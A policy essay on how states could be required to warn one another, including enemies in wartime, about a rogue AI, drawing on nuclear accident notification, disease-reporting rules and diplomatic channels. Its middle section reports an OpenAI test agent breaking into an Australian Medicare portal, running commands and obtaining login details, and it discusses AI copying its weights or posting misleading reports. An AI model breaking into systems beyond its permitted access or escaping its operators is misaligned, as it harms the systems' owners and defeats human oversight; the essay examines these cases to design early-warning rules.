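In late September and early October 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that forms in nuclear fuel. No government had reported a release. France's radiation safety institute calculated from the measurements and the weather that the material had probably come from between the Volga and the Urals. A large team of scientists later identified the likely source as Mayak, a Russian plant that reprocesses spent fuel. Russia's weather service confirmed very high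 readings near Mayak, but the plant's state-owned operator denied responsibility. Russian officials suggested that the ruthenium might have come from a satellite that burned up.

The amounts that reached western Europe were too small to harm anyone, so even if Mayak was the source, Russia could argue that the cloud never reached the treaty's threshold. Outsiders still have no official account of what happened.

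The explosion at Nyonoksa, a Russian naval test site on the White Sea, exposed a different gap in the duty to notify. On August 8, 2019, the defense ministry announced that a liquid-fueled rocket engine had exploded and that radiation levels were normal. The nearby city of Severodvinsk posted a notice reporting a brief rise in radiation, then took it down. Two days later, Russia's nuclear corporation admitted that five of its employees had died while working on a device with a radioactive power source. The United States concluded that a nuclear reaction had caused the explosion while a Russian team was recovering a nuclear-powered missile.

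The words "wherever located" might cover the missile if it contained a reactor, but Russia could treat the explosion as a weapons accident and not report it. Within days, four Russian stations that monitor the air for signs of nuclear tests had stopped sending data abroad. Russian officials said that sharing it was voluntary. If states copied the nuclear rules unchanged, a government could probably also avoid reporting a rogue AI that escaped from a military program.

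The war in Ukraine is a harder test, because the two sides were fighting around nuclear plants. Russian forces seized the Zaporizhzhia plant, Europe's largest, in March 2022. Ukraine's regulator kept reporting to the IAEA, which published frequent updates. The agency stationed staff at the plant in September 2022 and later at Ukraine's other nuclear sites. When a drone struck the shelter over Chernobyl's ruined reactor in February 2025, agency staff there heard the explosion and could report the same day that radiation had not risen. Ukraine blamed Russia, which denied responsibility, and the agency described the damage without blaming either side.

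No large release tested the duty to notify during these events. The occupiers sometimes restricted what the agency's staff could see, but the staff could still supply facts that neither government would have accepted from the other. The occupation also made it unclear which government would have to report an accident, because the plant legally belonged to Ukraine but Russia controlled it. An AI that escaped from a data center in occupied territory would raise the same question. The simplest answer is probably to require both governments to report what they know.

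### The general duty to warn

A state may have to warn others even when no treaty covers the danger. In October 1946, two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain sued Albania in the first case before the International Court of Justice, which ruled on the merits in April 1949. The court held that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge, and that Albania should therefore have warned approaching ships, though it did not find that Albania had laid them. Albanian lookouts had seen the destroyers almost two hours before the first explosion, but nobody tried to warn them. The court later ordered Albania to pay about £844,000.

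The court based the duty partly on every state's obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory" to be used for acts that violate other states' rights. It also cited "elementary considerations of humanity, even more exacting in peace than in war". That wording suggests the duty is weaker in wartime but still applies.

A government that knows a rogue AI is attacking other countries from its data centers is in a position much like Albania's. The similarity is strongest when the AI threatens hospitals or other civilian services, and weaker when it hits only military targets, because a belligerent has no general duty to protect the enemy's army.

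It is hard to prove what a government knew. The court allowed Britain to rely on circumstantial evidence because Albania alone controlled the coast, but it refused to assume that a state knows everything that happens on its territory. Albania was watching that coast closely, whereas few governments can see what is running in privately owned data centers, and a government might even prefer not to look. A useful rule for AI would have to make companies report quickly to their own government, so that it knows enough to owe other states a warning.

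### An OpenAI agent in an Australian government portal

The nearest AI case so far involved a company and a friendly government. In June 2026, OpenAI was testing an internal model without the safeguards of its public products. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that the model was asked to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. When the model couldn't find the figures, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It ran commands and saved files on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records.

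Much of the timeline comes from government emails and text messages in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The contacts of September 15 and 22 come from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian.

| Date (2026) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| June 18 | The agent enters the portal (early on June 19 in Canberra) |
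| August 11–12 | OpenAI identifies the intrusion while reviewing old test runs |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| September 11 | Staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| September 15 | The agency confirms the weakness and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency |
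| About September 19 | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learn of the breach |
| September 22 | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details |
| September 23 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public |

OpenAI's warning came 84 days after the intrusion. For the first 54 days, the company didn't know what its agent had done, but it then waited another 30. The Soviet government admitted the Chernobyl accident less than three days after it happened. The harm from OpenAI's intrusion was far smaller, however. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, describing the information as "not particularly sensitive".

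Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to give the Australians a full account. The company has since said that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. In its September email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had obtained login details, but according to EconoTimes, the company later said that the agent had obtained them. Anyone who relied on the email might have left stolen passwords in use.

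Australia caused part of the delay. OpenAI's email offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but the agency took 12 days to ask for more. According to ABC News, officials were not confident that they knew what the agent had been doing until the technical briefing on September 22. The nuclear convention's contact points are permanently staffed so that messages do not wait in an inbox that staff check once a day.

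OpenAI also had to judge which incidents were serious enough to report. Smalley and Greig report that OpenAI left out one involving the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare because the activity "seemed consistent with public access". But Information Age reports that the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from the institute before turning to Medicare. A rule that covers only successful break-ins would miss failed attempts like this, which can be valuable early warnings.

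A second late disclosure concerned an OpenAI model that had collected unpublished fire statistics from a New South Wales government service. State officials believed this had also happened in June but heard of it only on October 1, according to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026).

No international rule clearly required OpenAI to warn Australia. The nuclear convention covers only radioactive releases. The duty in the Corfu Channel judgment binds states, so the United States would have owed Australia a warning only once US officials knew of the intrusion. Australia had no dedicated AI safety law, though its government plans to introduce one in 2027. Albanese said an inquiry would consider criminal charges over the break-in, which is separate from a duty to report it.

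The closest written deadline was in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that OpenAI had signed the code, which gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after becoming aware of it. Counting from August 11, the deadline would have been August 16. But these reports go to the EU's AI Office, and it is uncertain whether the code covers an internal research model that broke into an Australian server. OpenAI published its own voluntary scheme, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, on September 16, six days after it emailed Australia.

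### What an AI notification would have to contain

A warning about a rogue AI should probably come in two parts, like a nuclear one. The first has to leave within minutes and contain only what the sender already knows. For example:

> At about 04:00 UTC today we lost control of an AI model in a data center near our capital. It has copied itself to other computers, including at least two in your territory. We do not know how many copies exist. We have disconnected the data center. We will send the addresses of the affected machines within one hour, and an update every three hours after that. Our technical contact will answer this line at all times.

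The second part would carry the details. Most of the nuclear convention's list has a counterpart for AI:

| Nuclear notification | AI notification |
| --- | --- |
| Time, place and nature of the accident | When the developer lost control, when anyone noticed, and where the AI was running |
| Facility or activity | Which model it is, who built it, and whether it was in testing, commercial use or military use |
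| Cause and expected development | How it got out, and whether anyone can still give it orders |
| Make-up and quantity of the release | Whether the weights have left, digital fingerprints for recognizing the files, the chips that a copy needs, and any stolen passwords |
| Weather and water conditions | The networks and cloud services through which it could reach the recipient |
| Radiation measurements | Addresses it has contacted, and the traces it leaves on a machine |
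| Protective measures | What the sender has shut down, and how to close the security holes that the AI uses |
| Behavior of the release over time | How fast it copies itself, what it seems to want, and how it reacts to removal |

The sender should mark each item as confirmed, suspected or unknown, and correct mistakes as soon as it finds them. Some of this information is dangerous to share in wartime, because a description of an unrepaired security hole also shows how to attack anyone who has the same software. The sender could share the affected addresses and file fingerprints first, since these help the recipient search its own machines and reveal less.

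A belligerent must also decide whether to warn the enemy privately, through a neutral body or in public. A private message is less humiliating and can carry more detail, but it needs a working communication link, such as the channel the United States and China have agreed on for AI incidents. A public statement needs no such link and also reaches neutral countries. But it may cause panic, and a rogue AI with internet access could read it and learn what its pursuers know.

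### Why an AI accident is easier to hide

Fallout is hard to hide because other countries can measure it. Sweden detected the Chernobyl accident before the Soviet Union disclosed it, and European scientists could narrow down the source of the ruthenium cloud while Russia denied responsibility. A government that expects its neighbors to find out has less to gain from silence.

Copied software may leave nothing for a neighbor to detect. Stolen model weights look like any other large file, and encryption can hide their contents in transit. Australia's systems did not detect the Medicare intrusion, and the government learned of it only because OpenAI reported it. Albanese said the investigation would also examine that failure, according to Reuters' *Australia says OpenAI agent hacked into government website* (2026). Victims sometimes notice an intruder without knowing whose it is, as Hugging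 Face did in July.

Fallout also weakens with distance and time, while a copy of an AI works as well abroad as at home. If states had to warn others only once harm was visible in other countries, the warning would therefore come too late. It would be better to require a warning as soon as a developer has lost control of a system that can copy itself and reach outside networks, even if nobody has yet found a copy abroad.

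In one way, a warning is more useful for AI than for radiation. A country can't stop a radioactive cloud, but if it learns about a rogue AI in time, it can fix vulnerable systems before a copy gets in. Australia shut the Medicare portal and moved its data to more secure systems once it learned the portal was vulnerable.

A government that receives no warning can still look for signs of concealment. After Nyonoksa, it was suspicious that the monitoring stations had stopped sending data. An enemy hiding a rogue AI might suddenly take several data centers offline, replace passwords across its government or withdraw an AI system that its forces had been using. These actions also have ordinary wartime explanations, so they don't prove that an AI has escaped, but they justify asking the enemy about it and searching at home. Governments have similar reasons to hide disease outbreaks, which can also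 spread for some time before anyone abroad notices.

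## Getting states to report what they would rather hide: disease outbreaks

Governments hide disease outbreaks for reasons that would also apply to hiding a rogue AI. News of an outbreak can drive away tourists and trading partners and embarrass the officials who should have prevented it. In a war, it can also reveal to the enemy that the army is sick. Nearly every state has accepted rules meant to overcome this reluctance, and researchers have measured how long outbreaks still take to be reported.

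### Censorship of the 1918 influenza

The influenza pandemic of 1918 and 1919 killed about 50 million people, several times as many as the First World War. *Influenza Pandemic* (Phillips 2014) traces the first wave from rural Kansas in March 1918 to crowded American army camps, then by troopship to Britain and France. The armies had good reason to hide the outbreak. Germany had begun a major offensive that spring, and one of its commanders, Erich Ludendorff, complained of hearing every morning how many men had influenza and how weak the troops were.

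In Britain, the Defence of the Realm Act banned reports that might "cause disaffection or alarm", according to a book excerpt in Bunk. By 1918, according to Prospect, newspaper editors left out bad news automatically. Spain was neutral and did not censor its press, so much of the world first read about the influenza epidemic in reports from Madrid. As a result, many people concluded that the disease was Spanish and blamed Spain for it.

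The censorship was not complete, although *Spatial-temporal excess mortality patterns of the 1918–1919 influenza pandemic in Spain* states that the rest of Europe suppressed all news of the pandemic. The London Times was writing about a "Spanish" epidemic by June 2, and later that month it reported that people expected the disease in Britain. British papers could write freely about the disease as long as they did not suggest that it had started at home.

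Many Europeans who lived through the 1918 influenza never learned that it was a pandemic. *A Provincial Pandemic* (Eicher, 2025) draws on nearly 1,000 survivors' recollections from ten countries, which a popular historian collected in the early 1970s. An Italian doctor who was treating prisoners of war remembered being "completely unaware that it was an epidemic". Eicher blames this only partly on censorship. News also traveled badly, the disease moved fast, and people were too busy nursing the sick to ask about the next town. A government that admits to a rogue AI could face the same problem, because a warning helps only if it reaches people who have time to act on it.

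### SARS and the reform of the rules

International rules on reporting disease grew out of a conference on cholera in 1851. *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* describes the bargain behind them, in which states report outbreaks early and other states, in return, limit their restrictions on trade and travel.

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) showed how badly disease reporting could fail. The outbreak began in southern China on November 16, 2002, but Beijing did not report it to the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, until February 11, 2003, 87 days later. *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags* (McAlarnen, Smith and colleagues, 2014) recounts that an infected doctor then traveled from Guangzhou to Hong Kong and passed the virus to residents and international travelers. The virus reached 29 countries and infected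 more than 8,000 people.

Some of the delay was bureaucratic. *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency* (Lencucha and Bandara, 2021) cites research on a report marked "top secret" that reportedly sat for three days because nobody present had permission to open it. Guangzhou's government then declared the disease under control too early, and when critics attacked the response, the provincial government stopped reporting. The first alert came from a Canadian system, the Global Public Health Intelligence Network, which searches news reports for signs of outbreaks.

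### How the International Health Regulations work

WHO's members adopted the revised International Health Regulations in 2005, and they took effect in June 2007. They now cover 196 states, according to WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025). The current text, which appears in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), sets out the following procedure:

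1. **Detect and assess.** Each government must be able to assess any report of an urgent event within 48 hours.
2. **Apply the test in Annex 2.** A single unusual case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new type of human influenza always requires a report. For other events, officials ask whether the impact on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions. If they answer yes to any two of these questions, they must report.
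3. **Notify.** The government must tell WHO within 24 hours of completing the assessment, through an office that WHO can reach at any time. It must then keep sending details such as case numbers and laboratory results.
4. **Answer questions.** WHO may also use unofficial reports. It must ask the government concerned to verify them, and the government has 24 hours to reply and to provide what it knows.
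5. **Accept or refuse help.** WHO offers to help assess the danger. If the government refuses and the risk is great enough, WHO should share what it knows with other states.

The test lets officials report a disease they can't yet name. It also counts the risk of trade restrictions as a reason to report, although that risk gives the government concerned a reason to keep quiet.

The time limits are weaker than they look, because the 24 hours for notifying begin only when the assessment ends. In the talks on amending the rules, Russia, Malaysia, India, the United States and New Zealand proposed making the 48-hour limit on assessment part of the duty to notify (WHO, 2023). The final text left the article on notification without a deadline for the assessment, so a reluctant government can delay notifying by continuing to assess. Delays can also be innocent. For example, the UK government's protocol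 requires the health ministry to sign off before the responsible office reports even a confirmed case of a disease that must always be reported.

WHO normally keeps governments' reports confidential. It can share them with other states if it has confirmed international spread, its director-general has declared an international emergency, or there is evidence that the reporting government cannot contain the disease. It may inform the public if news of the event is already out. The director-general must consult the affected government before declaring an emergency, but the process goes ahead if they don't agree within 48 hours, so the government can delay a declaration but not block it.

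Governments must also report dangers they find abroad. If a traveler brings a disease into a country, that country should tell WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable. An outbreak can therefore come to light through any country it reaches, as the influenza did through Spain.

### COVID-19 in Wuhan

The hardest test of the rules came in December 2019, when people in Wuhan, China, began to fall ill with pneumonia of unknown cause.

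| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| First half of December 2019 | The earliest known patients develop symptoms |
| December 27 | A hospital doctor reports unusual cases to local health authorities |
| December 30 | Wuhan's health commission sends hospitals urgent internal notices, which leak online. ProMED, a network that circulates reports of outbreaks, asks its readers for information |
| December 31 | The commission announces 27 cases. WHO's office in China finds the statement on the commission's website |
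| January 1, 2020 | WHO asks China for information |
| January 3 | China reports 44 cases. Police in Wuhan reprimand Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues |
| January 11 | Chinese scientists publish the virus's genome, which other Chinese laboratories had worked out more than a week earlier |
| January 20 | Chinese officials confirm that the virus spreads between people |
| January 30 | WHO declares an international emergency |

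The world heard of COVID-19 about three weeks after the first known illness, far sooner than it had heard of SARS. Outsiders could see leaked notices within hours, so the outbreak would have been hard to hide for long. But WHO learned of it from a public web page before receiving any notification, and China took about two days instead of one to reply to WHO's request.

China was slower to release information that outsiders could not easily find out, such as the genome and the evidence that the virus was contagious. Lencucha and Bandara caution that it may take a long time to establish how much China withheld deliberately. For AI, outside detectors might likewise reveal an intrusion while the developer's government withheld the most important facts, such as whether anyone could still shut the system down.

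### How long the world waits to hear

*Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016) examined 347 outbreaks in WHO's records and found that the median outbreak took 20 days to discover and 32 days to become public. WHO published its own report after 49 days. Outbreaks were discovered faster after the revised rules took effect in 2007, but the time until the public heard about them did not change significantly. The rules may not explain the faster discovery, because the improvement was largest when the researchers divided the data around 2005, before the rules applied.

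Kluberg and colleagues also sorted the outbreaks by how democratic the country was. They saw no clear trend in either delay, but the gap between the two is suggestive:

| Outbreaks, by country's political system | Median days to discovery | Median days to public report | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most democratic quarter | 17 | 23 | 6 |
| Second quarter | 23.5 | 32 | 8.5 |
| Third quarter | 35 | 47 | 12 |
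| Least democratic quarter | 10 | 32.5 | 22.5 |

The least democratic governments seem to have found outbreaks quickly and then delayed reporting them. But the difference between two medians is only a rough measure, and the figures for each group are quite uncertain. The data also omit outbreaks that governments hid completely, so the true delays are probably longer.

McAlarnen and colleagues found that countries with a freer press and more internet users reported outbreaks sooner. Their model predicts a delay of more than a month where nobody uses the internet, and of one day where 75% of people do. This is a correlation, and such countries differ from others in many other ways. But it fits the idea that a government reports an outbreak sooner when its citizens would reveal it anyway.

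*Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications* (Mondor, Brownstein and colleagues, 2012) examined 266 outbreaks and found that sources outside government were the first to make 39% of them public. These sources took a median of 23 days to report an outbreak, compared with 33 for governments, though the difference was not statistically significant. Governments became faster over the study period, perhaps partly because they faced competition from these sources.

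A warning can travel much faster inside a country. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, a study of five countries, found that detecting a health threat took a median of six days and notifying the country's own health authorities took less than one more. Officials may still block a warning on its way up. Talwar, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, asked 56 field epidemiologists what stops people from reporting. Half said staff shortages had a high impact, 43% said fear of punishment or blame did, and 39% said pressure not to report did. One described a town that would not declare a cholera outbreak because it depended on tourists.

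Only 20% of the epidemiologists surveyed thought that punishing people who fail to report would have a high impact, the lowest figure for any remedy. Training tied for the highest, at 71%. The sample was small and the respondents volunteered, but a government that wants early warning from its AI companies should probably be wary of relying on penalties alone.

### When honesty is punished

Other states have often broken their side of the bargain. After Mexico's outbreak of H1N1 influenza in 2009, its exports of chilled and fresh pork to Japan fell by more than 60%, according to Lencucha and Bandara. They note that perceived risk drove some such restrictions more than actual risk did. During the West African Ebola epidemic that began in 2014, more than 30% of governments went against WHO's advice on travel. Tourists stayed away from Kenya, which was far from the outbreak.

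South Africa had perhaps the clearest grievance. On November 24, 2021, it reported a new variant of the COVID-19 virus, later named Omicron, which its scientists had identified unusually quickly. Britain announced a ban on flights from South Africa and five neighboring countries the next day, and the European Union and the United States soon imposed their own restrictions. South Africa's government complained that the bans punished it for good science. Dutch laboratories later found the variant in a sample taken on November 19, so it had reached Europe before South Africa reported it.

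Indonesia stopped sharing samples of H5N1 bird flu with WHO's laboratories after it discovered that drug companies were patenting modified versions of the virus. In 2011 WHO introduced an arrangement that promised a fairer distribution of vaccines made from shared samples. A government that hands over a captured copy of an AI would similarly worry that the recipient could learn from it or put it to military use.

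### The 2024 amendments and the American withdrawal

WHO's members amended the regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect for most states on September 19, 2025. The director-general can now declare a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alarm. The amendments also strengthen WHO's duty to share information about an uncooperative government by changing "may" to "should". Other changes aim to give poorer countries better access to medicines and vaccines in an emergency, which could give them more reason to report outbreaks. A new committee oversees how states apply the rules but cannot punish states that break them.

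The United States rejected the amendments on July 18, 2025, one day before the deadline. *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), from the US health department (HHS), claims that the amendments would let WHO order global lockdowns. That is wrong, because the regulations define WHO's recommendations as non-binding advice. In a joint statement with the State Department, HHS also objected that the amendments did too little about WHO's susceptibility to political influence and censorship, "most notably from China". Italy also rejected the amendments, 9colonne reports.

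On January 22, 2026, the United States left WHO. HHS accused WHO of obstructing information sharing during the COVID-19 pandemic and said that WHO had not approved the withdrawal. The United States now plans to work directly with individual countries. The older version of the regulations presumably still binds the United States, since HHS had said that the amendments would apply regardless of membership unless the government rejected them.

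The withdrawal is a warning for any similar body for AI. WHO depends on governments for its information and has to consult them before it acts, so it can easily look too close to the government it is questioning. A body that handled AI incidents between states at war would have to keep the trust of both sides, although each would suspect it of favoring the other.

### What would make a government report a rogue AI

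Suppose a government would lose *C* by reporting an incident honestly and *E* if it were caught hiding it. If the chance of being caught is *q*, a government that considers only these losses will report when *C* < *qE*. If *E* is twice *C*, it will report only when it expects a better than even chance of being caught. Outside detectors encourage reporting by raising *q*, while travel bans discourage it by raising *C*.

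War weakens the incentive to report in two ways. Reporting an AI incident may reveal a military weakness, which raises *C*, and a government that the enemy already distrusts has less reputation to lose, which lowers *E*. The chance of being caught therefore has to be higher than in peacetime for governments to report. But a government also has a reason to warn its enemy, because the enemy can then remove its own copies of the AI, which could otherwise reinfect the country that gave the warning.

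Three groups outside government could raise the chance of discovery:

- **Cloud companies** could notice stolen accounts renting AI chips, or software that keeps reappearing after staff delete it. But they often can't read their customers' data, and they have commercial reasons to keep quiet. In a war, a company's own government might also forbid it to speak.
- **Security researchers** can set up deliberately vulnerable computers as traps and publish digital fingerprints of whatever breaks in. An enemy government could then search its own machines for the same files without having to trust the researchers.
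- **Network monitors**, such as companies and universities that measure internet traffic, could spot the same unusual scanning in many countries, or see data centers suddenly go offline. They would rarely know the reason.

Such detectors may find an intrusion without learning whose AI is behind it, as Hugging Face did, whereas a disease outbreak at least has a location. After an AI intrusion, an international body could first question the government whose territory contains the affected machines, and look for the developer afterwards.

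Outside reports can also be false. A belligerent might plant evidence of a rogue AI to make its enemy disconnect a data center, and the AI itself could post misleading reports. Asking for verification before acting, as WHO does, would help. Lencucha and Bandara point to a system for tracking attacks on health care that usefully labels each report as a rumor, possible, probable or confirmed. Sources would also need protection. The health regulations let WHO keep a source secret only where this is "duly justified", but an engineer who reports an AI incident during a war could be charged with helping the enemy.

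### A two-yes test for AI incidents

The questions in Annex 2 translate fairly easily:

| Disease outbreak | AI incident |
| --- | --- |
| Is the impact on public health serious? | Has the system done serious harm, or gained access that would let it do so? |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Has the system acted against its instructions, or in a way that its operators can't explain? |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Could it reach machines abroad, for example with stolen passwords or open internet access? |
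| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | If another state discovered it first, might that state cut network links or retaliate? |

Two yes answers would have been enough to catch the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal. The harm was modest, but the agent had broken in without authorization and was already in another country. The test would also have covered OpenAI's security alert of June 27, because the agents behind it were breaking their limits and could reach the internet. With 48 hours for assessment and 24 for notification, a report would have been due by June 30, eleven days before the attack on Hugging Face peaked. The staff might still have answered no, since they had judged the activity acceptable.

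In a war, the test would cover too much. Any deliberate AI attack on the enemy does serious harm and crosses a border, so the answer to two of the questions would be yes, and no government would report its own operations. The test should therefore require a yes to the second question, so that a government reports when its AI has done something its operators did not intend and at least one other answer is yes. A short list of events should also require a report in every case, like the four diseases in Annex 2. The list could include an AI copying its weights out of its operators' reach or entering nuclear command networks without orders.

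The deadlines would have to be much shorter than for disease. A 72-hour limit would be useless against an AI that can copy itself within an hour. States should probably have perhaps an hour from the first credible alert to report, and could send corrections later. If an outside detector raises the alarm first, the international body could ask both belligerents the same question at once, so that neither has to treat it as an accusation. If a government doesn't answer in time, the body should warn everyone else without waiting for it. Missing the deadline wouldn't prove that the government is hiding something, because the war or the AI may have cut its communications.

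## Reaching an enemy government when embassies are closed

A government that wants to warn its enemy about a rogue AI has to reach somebody who can act on the warning, usually without an embassy in the enemy's capital. International law keeps a few channels open in wartime, and governments have improvised others. A rogue AI makes all of them riskier because it might read the messages, block them or impersonate their senders.

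### The law that survives the outbreak of war

The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961, which nearly every state has joined, covers the closing of embassies. Even in an armed conflict, the host government must let the diplomats leave and must protect the embassy's building and archives. Under Article 45, their government can ask a third country, known as a protecting power, to look after its property, citizens and other interests, if the host accepts that country.

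The protecting power's embassy keeps its usual privileges. It can send messages in code, and its couriers can carry sealed bags that nobody may open or hold. Countries along the route must let official messages and couriers through. But the embassy needs the host's consent to use a radio transmitter, so a neutral country that wants radio as a backup should ask for it before a war starts.

The Geneva Conventions of 1949 give protecting powers a narrower job: checking how each side treats prisoners, the wounded and civilians. Both belligerents and the neutral country must agree to the appointment. To speed this up, a 1977 protocol lets the Red Cross ask each side for a list of at least five acceptable countries and look for a match. A warning about a rogue AI fits better under the Vienna version, which covers a government's "interests", because these can include almost anything.

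The Hague Regulations of 1907 still govern contact at the front. An army may send an envoy under a white flag, with a flag-bearer, an interpreter and a musician. The enemy must not attack them, but it doesn't have to receive them, and it may stop them from gathering information. These rules would help engineers who had to cross the front to reach a data center. They are less useful for a first warning, because the envoy meets a local commander who can't disconnect a country's networks.

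Governments may also want to keep using agreements they made in peacetime. In 2011 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, published articles on how war affects treaties. Under Article 3, an armed conflict does not automatically end or suspend a treaty between the belligerents. If the treaty has terms on armed conflict, those terms apply. Otherwise, whether it continues depends on its subject, purpose and number of parties, and on the scale and length of the war. The commission listed subjects on which treaties would normally continue, including diplomatic relations, the environment and the laws of war. A government that wants to suspend a treaty has to notify the other side, which may object.

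The articles are not binding and cover only treaties. An agreement to warn of AI incidents would therefore be safest as a treaty that explicitly stays in force during armed conflict.

### How a protecting power carries a message

Switzerland has represented the United States in Iran since 1980, after the two countries broke off relations over the American hostages in Tehran. Pakistan's embassy in Washington houses the office that handles Iranian interests. An urgent American message goes through these steps:

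1. The State Department gives a written text to the Swiss.
2. Swiss diplomats encrypt it and send it over their own government's network, which links Washington, Bern and Tehran.
3. The Swiss ambassador in Tehran asks for an immediate appointment at the foreign ministry.
4. The ambassador hands over the text unchanged and notes any spoken reply.
5. Iranian officials take the message to the leadership, which decides whether and how to answer.
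6. The answer returns by the same route.

The Swiss used this procedure in January 2020, within hours of an American drone strike that killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. The Wall Street Journal reported that the first message, which urged Iran not to escalate, arrived on an encrypted fax machine in a sealed room at the Swiss embassy. The ambassador delivered it by hand that morning. Iran's foreign minister responded angrily, but the two governments kept exchanging messages that were calmer than their public statements. After Iran fired missiles at American bases in Iraq on January 8, it signaled through the Swiss that its retaliation was over.

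A few hours later, an Iranian air defense crew near Tehran mistook a Ukrainian airliner for a cruise missile and shot it down, killing all 176 people on board. The channel had helped the leaders understand each other, but the crew was still expecting an attack. A message about a rogue AI could fail in a similar way if it reached the president's office but not the engineers in the data centers.

The Falklands War of 1982 shows that a warning can reach an enemy government and still leave room for dispute. Switzerland represented Britain in Buenos Aires, and Brazil represented Argentina in London. Britain had declared an exclusion zone of 200 nautical miles around the islands. On April 23 it warned Argentina through the Swiss embassy that it would also respond to threatening ships and aircraft elsewhere. On May 2 a British submarine sank the cruiser *General Belgrano* outside the zone, and 323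 people died. Argentine naval commanders later accepted that they had understood the warning, but much of the public knew mainly about the zone, and the argument over the sinking lasted for years. A government warning its enemy that it was about to cut network links to stop an AI would also have to specify which links it meant and what else it might do.

A simpler channel helped end the fighting. For about a week in June, a Spanish-speaking British officer called the Argentine headquarters in Stanley over a civilian radio network that doctors used. The Argentines listened without replying until June 14, the day they surrendered. A sender who gets no answer can't assume that nobody heard. But silence would be much more dangerous when dealing with a rogue AI, so the two sides would need a way to acknowledge a message without commenting on it.

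### Why formal appointments became rare

During the Second World War, Switzerland alone represented 35 states in more than 200 mandates. Since 1949, by the usual count, belligerents have used protecting powers under the Geneva Conventions in only five conflicts, most recently the Falklands War. Diplomatic mandates like the Swiss one in Iran are more common, but they also depend on consent. In 2022 Ukraine asked Switzerland to represent it in Moscow, and Switzerland agreed. Russia refused, arguing that Switzerland had given up its neutrality by joining Western sanctions.

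Governments have several reasons to avoid formally appointing a protecting power. Doing so may seem to recognize an enemy whose legitimacy they deny, or to admit that a "special operation" is a war. Some belligerents never break off relations, so they don't need one. Others don't want a neutral country inspecting their prison camps. In a large war, few countries still look neutral to both sides.

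The International Committee of the Red Cross has taken over most of the humanitarian work. The Geneva Conventions let it offer its services without an invitation, although the belligerents can decline. Its delegates visit prisoners, carry family messages and often stay in a country after diplomats have left. It normally keeps what it learns confidential. The Red Cross could plausibly carry a warning about an AI that was attacking hospitals or water systems. But it would probably be reluctant to discuss military computers, because a belligerent that suspected it of helping the enemy could shut it out of the prison camps.

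Belligerents now mostly send political messages through mediators. Oman has long carried messages between Washington and Tehran. Turkey and the UN arranged the 2022 deal that let Ukraine export grain across the Black Sea. Russia and Ukraine signed separate copies of the same text, so neither had to sign an agreement with the other. By August 2025, the United Arab Emirates had helped the two countries exchange more than 4,600 prisoners. None of these mediators needed a formal appointment, and each side could deny that it was negotiating.

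A prepared mediator can work quickly. On June 23, 2025, Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar, after giving advance notice. Qatar then helped secure Iran's agreement to a ceasefire with Israel, which President Trump announced within about six hours of the attack.

In the larger war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026, Pakistan became the main go-between, and Egypt and Turkey also passed messages. In late March, Pakistan delivered a 15-point American proposal to Tehran. On April 7, its prime minister publicly asked Trump to postpone a threatened attack for two weeks, and Trump agreed that evening, less than two hours before the deadline. The ceasefire came 38 days into the war, though the last exchange took only hours.

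Most of those 38 days went into deciding what to accept, so a faster line would not have shortened them much. The enemy should respond more quickly to a first warning about an AI, since the sender is asking it only to search its own machines. But an official could still delay handling the message. The governments would need duty officers with authority to acknowledge a warning and start a search before the leadership has met.

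Mediators can also change a message. In a negotiation, a good mediator may help by softening an insult or leaving out a demand that would end the talks. But in a technical warning, one wrong character in a network address makes the address useless. The sender should therefore give the mediator a written text and ask the recipient to read the important parts back.

A protecting power or a mediator can lose its own presence in the enemy's capital. On June 20, 2025, a week into Israel's air campaign, Switzerland temporarily closed its embassy in Tehran and withdrew the staff. It still represented American interests in Iran, but no longer had an ambassador in the city to deliver a letter. New York is a useful fallback because the United States has agreed to let other countries' representatives reach the UN there, whatever its relations with their governments.

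### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China have agreed to create a communication line specifically for AI incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping decided in Beijing in May 2026 to start government talks on AI. The previous official talks took place in May 2024 (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*).

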